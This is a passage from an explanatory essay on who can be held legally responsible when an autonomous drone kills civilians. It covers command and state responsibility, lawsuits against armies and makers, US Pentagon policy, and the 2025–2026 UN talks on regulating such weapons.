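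Commanders are hard to convict even when their subordinates are human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it is to investigate troops in another country. Considering such difficulties makes the modern rule fairer than the verdict against General Yamashita, but it also lets a commander argue that she could have done little more.

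### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. Under rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The colonel belongs to her country's armed forces, so launching the drone counts as that country's conduct, regardless of whether the drone is a tool or an agent.

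The passengers' government still has to show a breach of the law of war, and the deaths of fourteen civilians aren't enough to prove one. The law forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires armies to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The colonel's government could reply that it tested the drone, chose a quiet road and had no practical way to check further. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the principle of discrimination.

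A claims commission examined such a mistake after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft bombed a neighborhood around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele, killing dozens of civilians. The commission did not find that Eritrea had aimed at them, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It could do this without convicting a pilot. The busy highway would be a similar case, since the colonel could have chosen another road or kept a person watching the camera.

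A responsible state owes full reparation, which can include an acknowledgment of the breach or a formal apology as well as money. The families might get some of the answers that a criminal trial would have given. But the claim normally belongs to their government, which may prefer not to press it. The claim also needs a court or commission that both countries accept. If the passengers were citizens of the country that launched the drone, no other government would normally have a claim on their behalf.

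### Suing the army or the maker

The families could try to bring their own lawsuit, as relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 did. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The relatives sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis system for design defects.

A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992. Americans and foreigners can sue the US government for many kinds of negligence, but Congress excluded claims arising from combat in wartime. The court extended this protection to the system's makers, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force at. The court did not decide whether the system was defective. The families lost their claim for money and their chance to question the system's designers.

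American makers have a further defense. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A drone maker could satisfy these conditions even if its drone mistakes buses for trucks.

Suing in their own country would seldom help the bus passengers' families, because national courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state for what its armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012, in a case about German atrocities in Italy during the Second World War.

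Iran's government had more success than the relatives. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States did not admit legal liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, Davey (2016) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says that the American military could sue the supplier of a bad weapon, but that a person it wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse." This is largely true, but there are exceptions. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to compensate relatives of Afghans killed when Dutch forces bombed a walled compound in 2007, because the government had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. Under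 that approach, an army would have to explain an attack by an autonomous drone even if the drone's decision was opaque, so the opacity would weaken the army's case rather than the victims'.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a broader remedy in *War Torts* (2016), under which states would have to pay for serious harm that autonomous weapons cause in violation of the law of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. This would give the victims' families compensation, which is what they most obviously lack. But states would first have to agree to it, and those that expect to use the weapons most have the least reason to agree.

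### What the United States requires of its commanders

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't define "appropriate," and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

An American colonel who launched the drone would have to use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and her rules of engagement. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for training that explains what a weapon can and can't do. If the drone couldn't finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it would have to stop or prompt an operator for instructions. Senior officials generally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and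 again before the military fields it. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military needs.

These rules would help investigators decide whether the colonel had been careless. They would help the families less, because the directive is internal policy. It gives outsiders no right to sue, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

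A developer might try to set stricter limits by contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

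A developer can ask for limits and refuse to sell without them, but the government can turn to a competitor and may also penalize the company. That makes it hard to hold developers answerable for how an army uses their products. The company that trained the drone should answer for error rates it concealed, but not for the colonel's choice of a busy highway.

### Do the weapons need new rules?

Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that existing law would let almost everyone involved with a fully autonomous weapon escape liability, for much the same reasons that the colonel and the drone's maker might. The organization warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that civilians would remain dangerously exposed if governments failed to act.

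The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, also wants a binding treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would bar armies from using autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

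The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. In the ICRC's example, an army may attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon reaches it. A tank doesn't change in this way. The rule would prevent that error but not the one in the colonel's case, because her drone was searching for trucks, and a military truck is military by nature. To protect the passengers, a treaty would also have to limit where such drones may search and set how well they must tell trucks from buses.

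Russia's delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that there are no convincing arguments for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. He added that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep them under human control. Türkiye also opposes a treaty. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate insists that references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant human control.

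These states are right that attacking civilians is already illegal, whatever weapon an army uses. But under existing law, the case often depends on what the colonel knew or what precautions were feasible, and both are hard for outsiders to prove. A treaty that limited the area, duration and number of attacks would make some violations much easier to prove. If it allowed her drone one attack per mission and the drone made five, investigators could prove the violation from its flight log.

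Such a treaty would still not make the colonel's carelessness a war crime, and the ICRC's two rules would not give the families a right to compensation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Human control makes it easier to identify who should answer for an attack, but the families also need a court that will hear their case.

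### The draft rules on control and accountability

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

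The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, would prohibit an army from using such a weapon if it can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess whether the weapon's use is lawful.
- They limit its types of targets, area of operation, duration and number of attacks, so that they can anticipate and control its effects.
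- The weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can disable or destroy itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A limit of one attack would have made a large difference on the colonel's highway, where she could expect the drone to attack five civilian vehicles. The rule about learning would also exclude an aircraft like Sparrow's, whose behavior after a year of missions depends on what it has experienced. But the draft says governments "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must."

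Its accountability section is firmer in places. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines." States must ensure individual accountability and have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have violated the law of war. They should also train people in what the weapon can do and provide controls that operators can understand.

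Without an investigation, the bus passengers' families might never learn why the drone fired. But the draft requires only internal investigations and doesn't oblige the army to tell the families what it finds. The requirement of individual accountability also doesn't change Article 30, so a state could investigate honestly and conclude that nobody had committed a crime.

The experts changed the text before adopting it by consensus on September 4, 2026. The ICRC had objected in the August working paper that a July version no longer limited the weapons to military objects. Austria complained after the adoption that a few delegations had insisted on deleting important paragraphs and making fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress,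 but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The definition of an autonomous weapon caused difficulty until the last evening. The chair explained that it should depend on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. He also distinguished between weapons that choose targets from a category and weapons sent against a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. The colonel's drone selected its own target from all the trucks on a road, so it would count as an autonomous weapon. If she had sent it after one convoy that her staff had identified, it might have fallen outside the definition, even if it had hit a bus traveling alongside.

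### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The Convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

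The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said existing law was enough and objected to the procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the final night. It is a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

The supporters first gave up their demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

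The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." They are to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the member states will decide once they have a draft. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

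The word "negotiate" would have mattered less than its supporters hoped, because Russia or the United States could have blocked a treaty at the end of negotiations as easily as at the beginning. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties. A ban negotiated the same way could bind a colonel from Austria or Brazil, but probably not one from the countries that blocked the protocol in Geneva.
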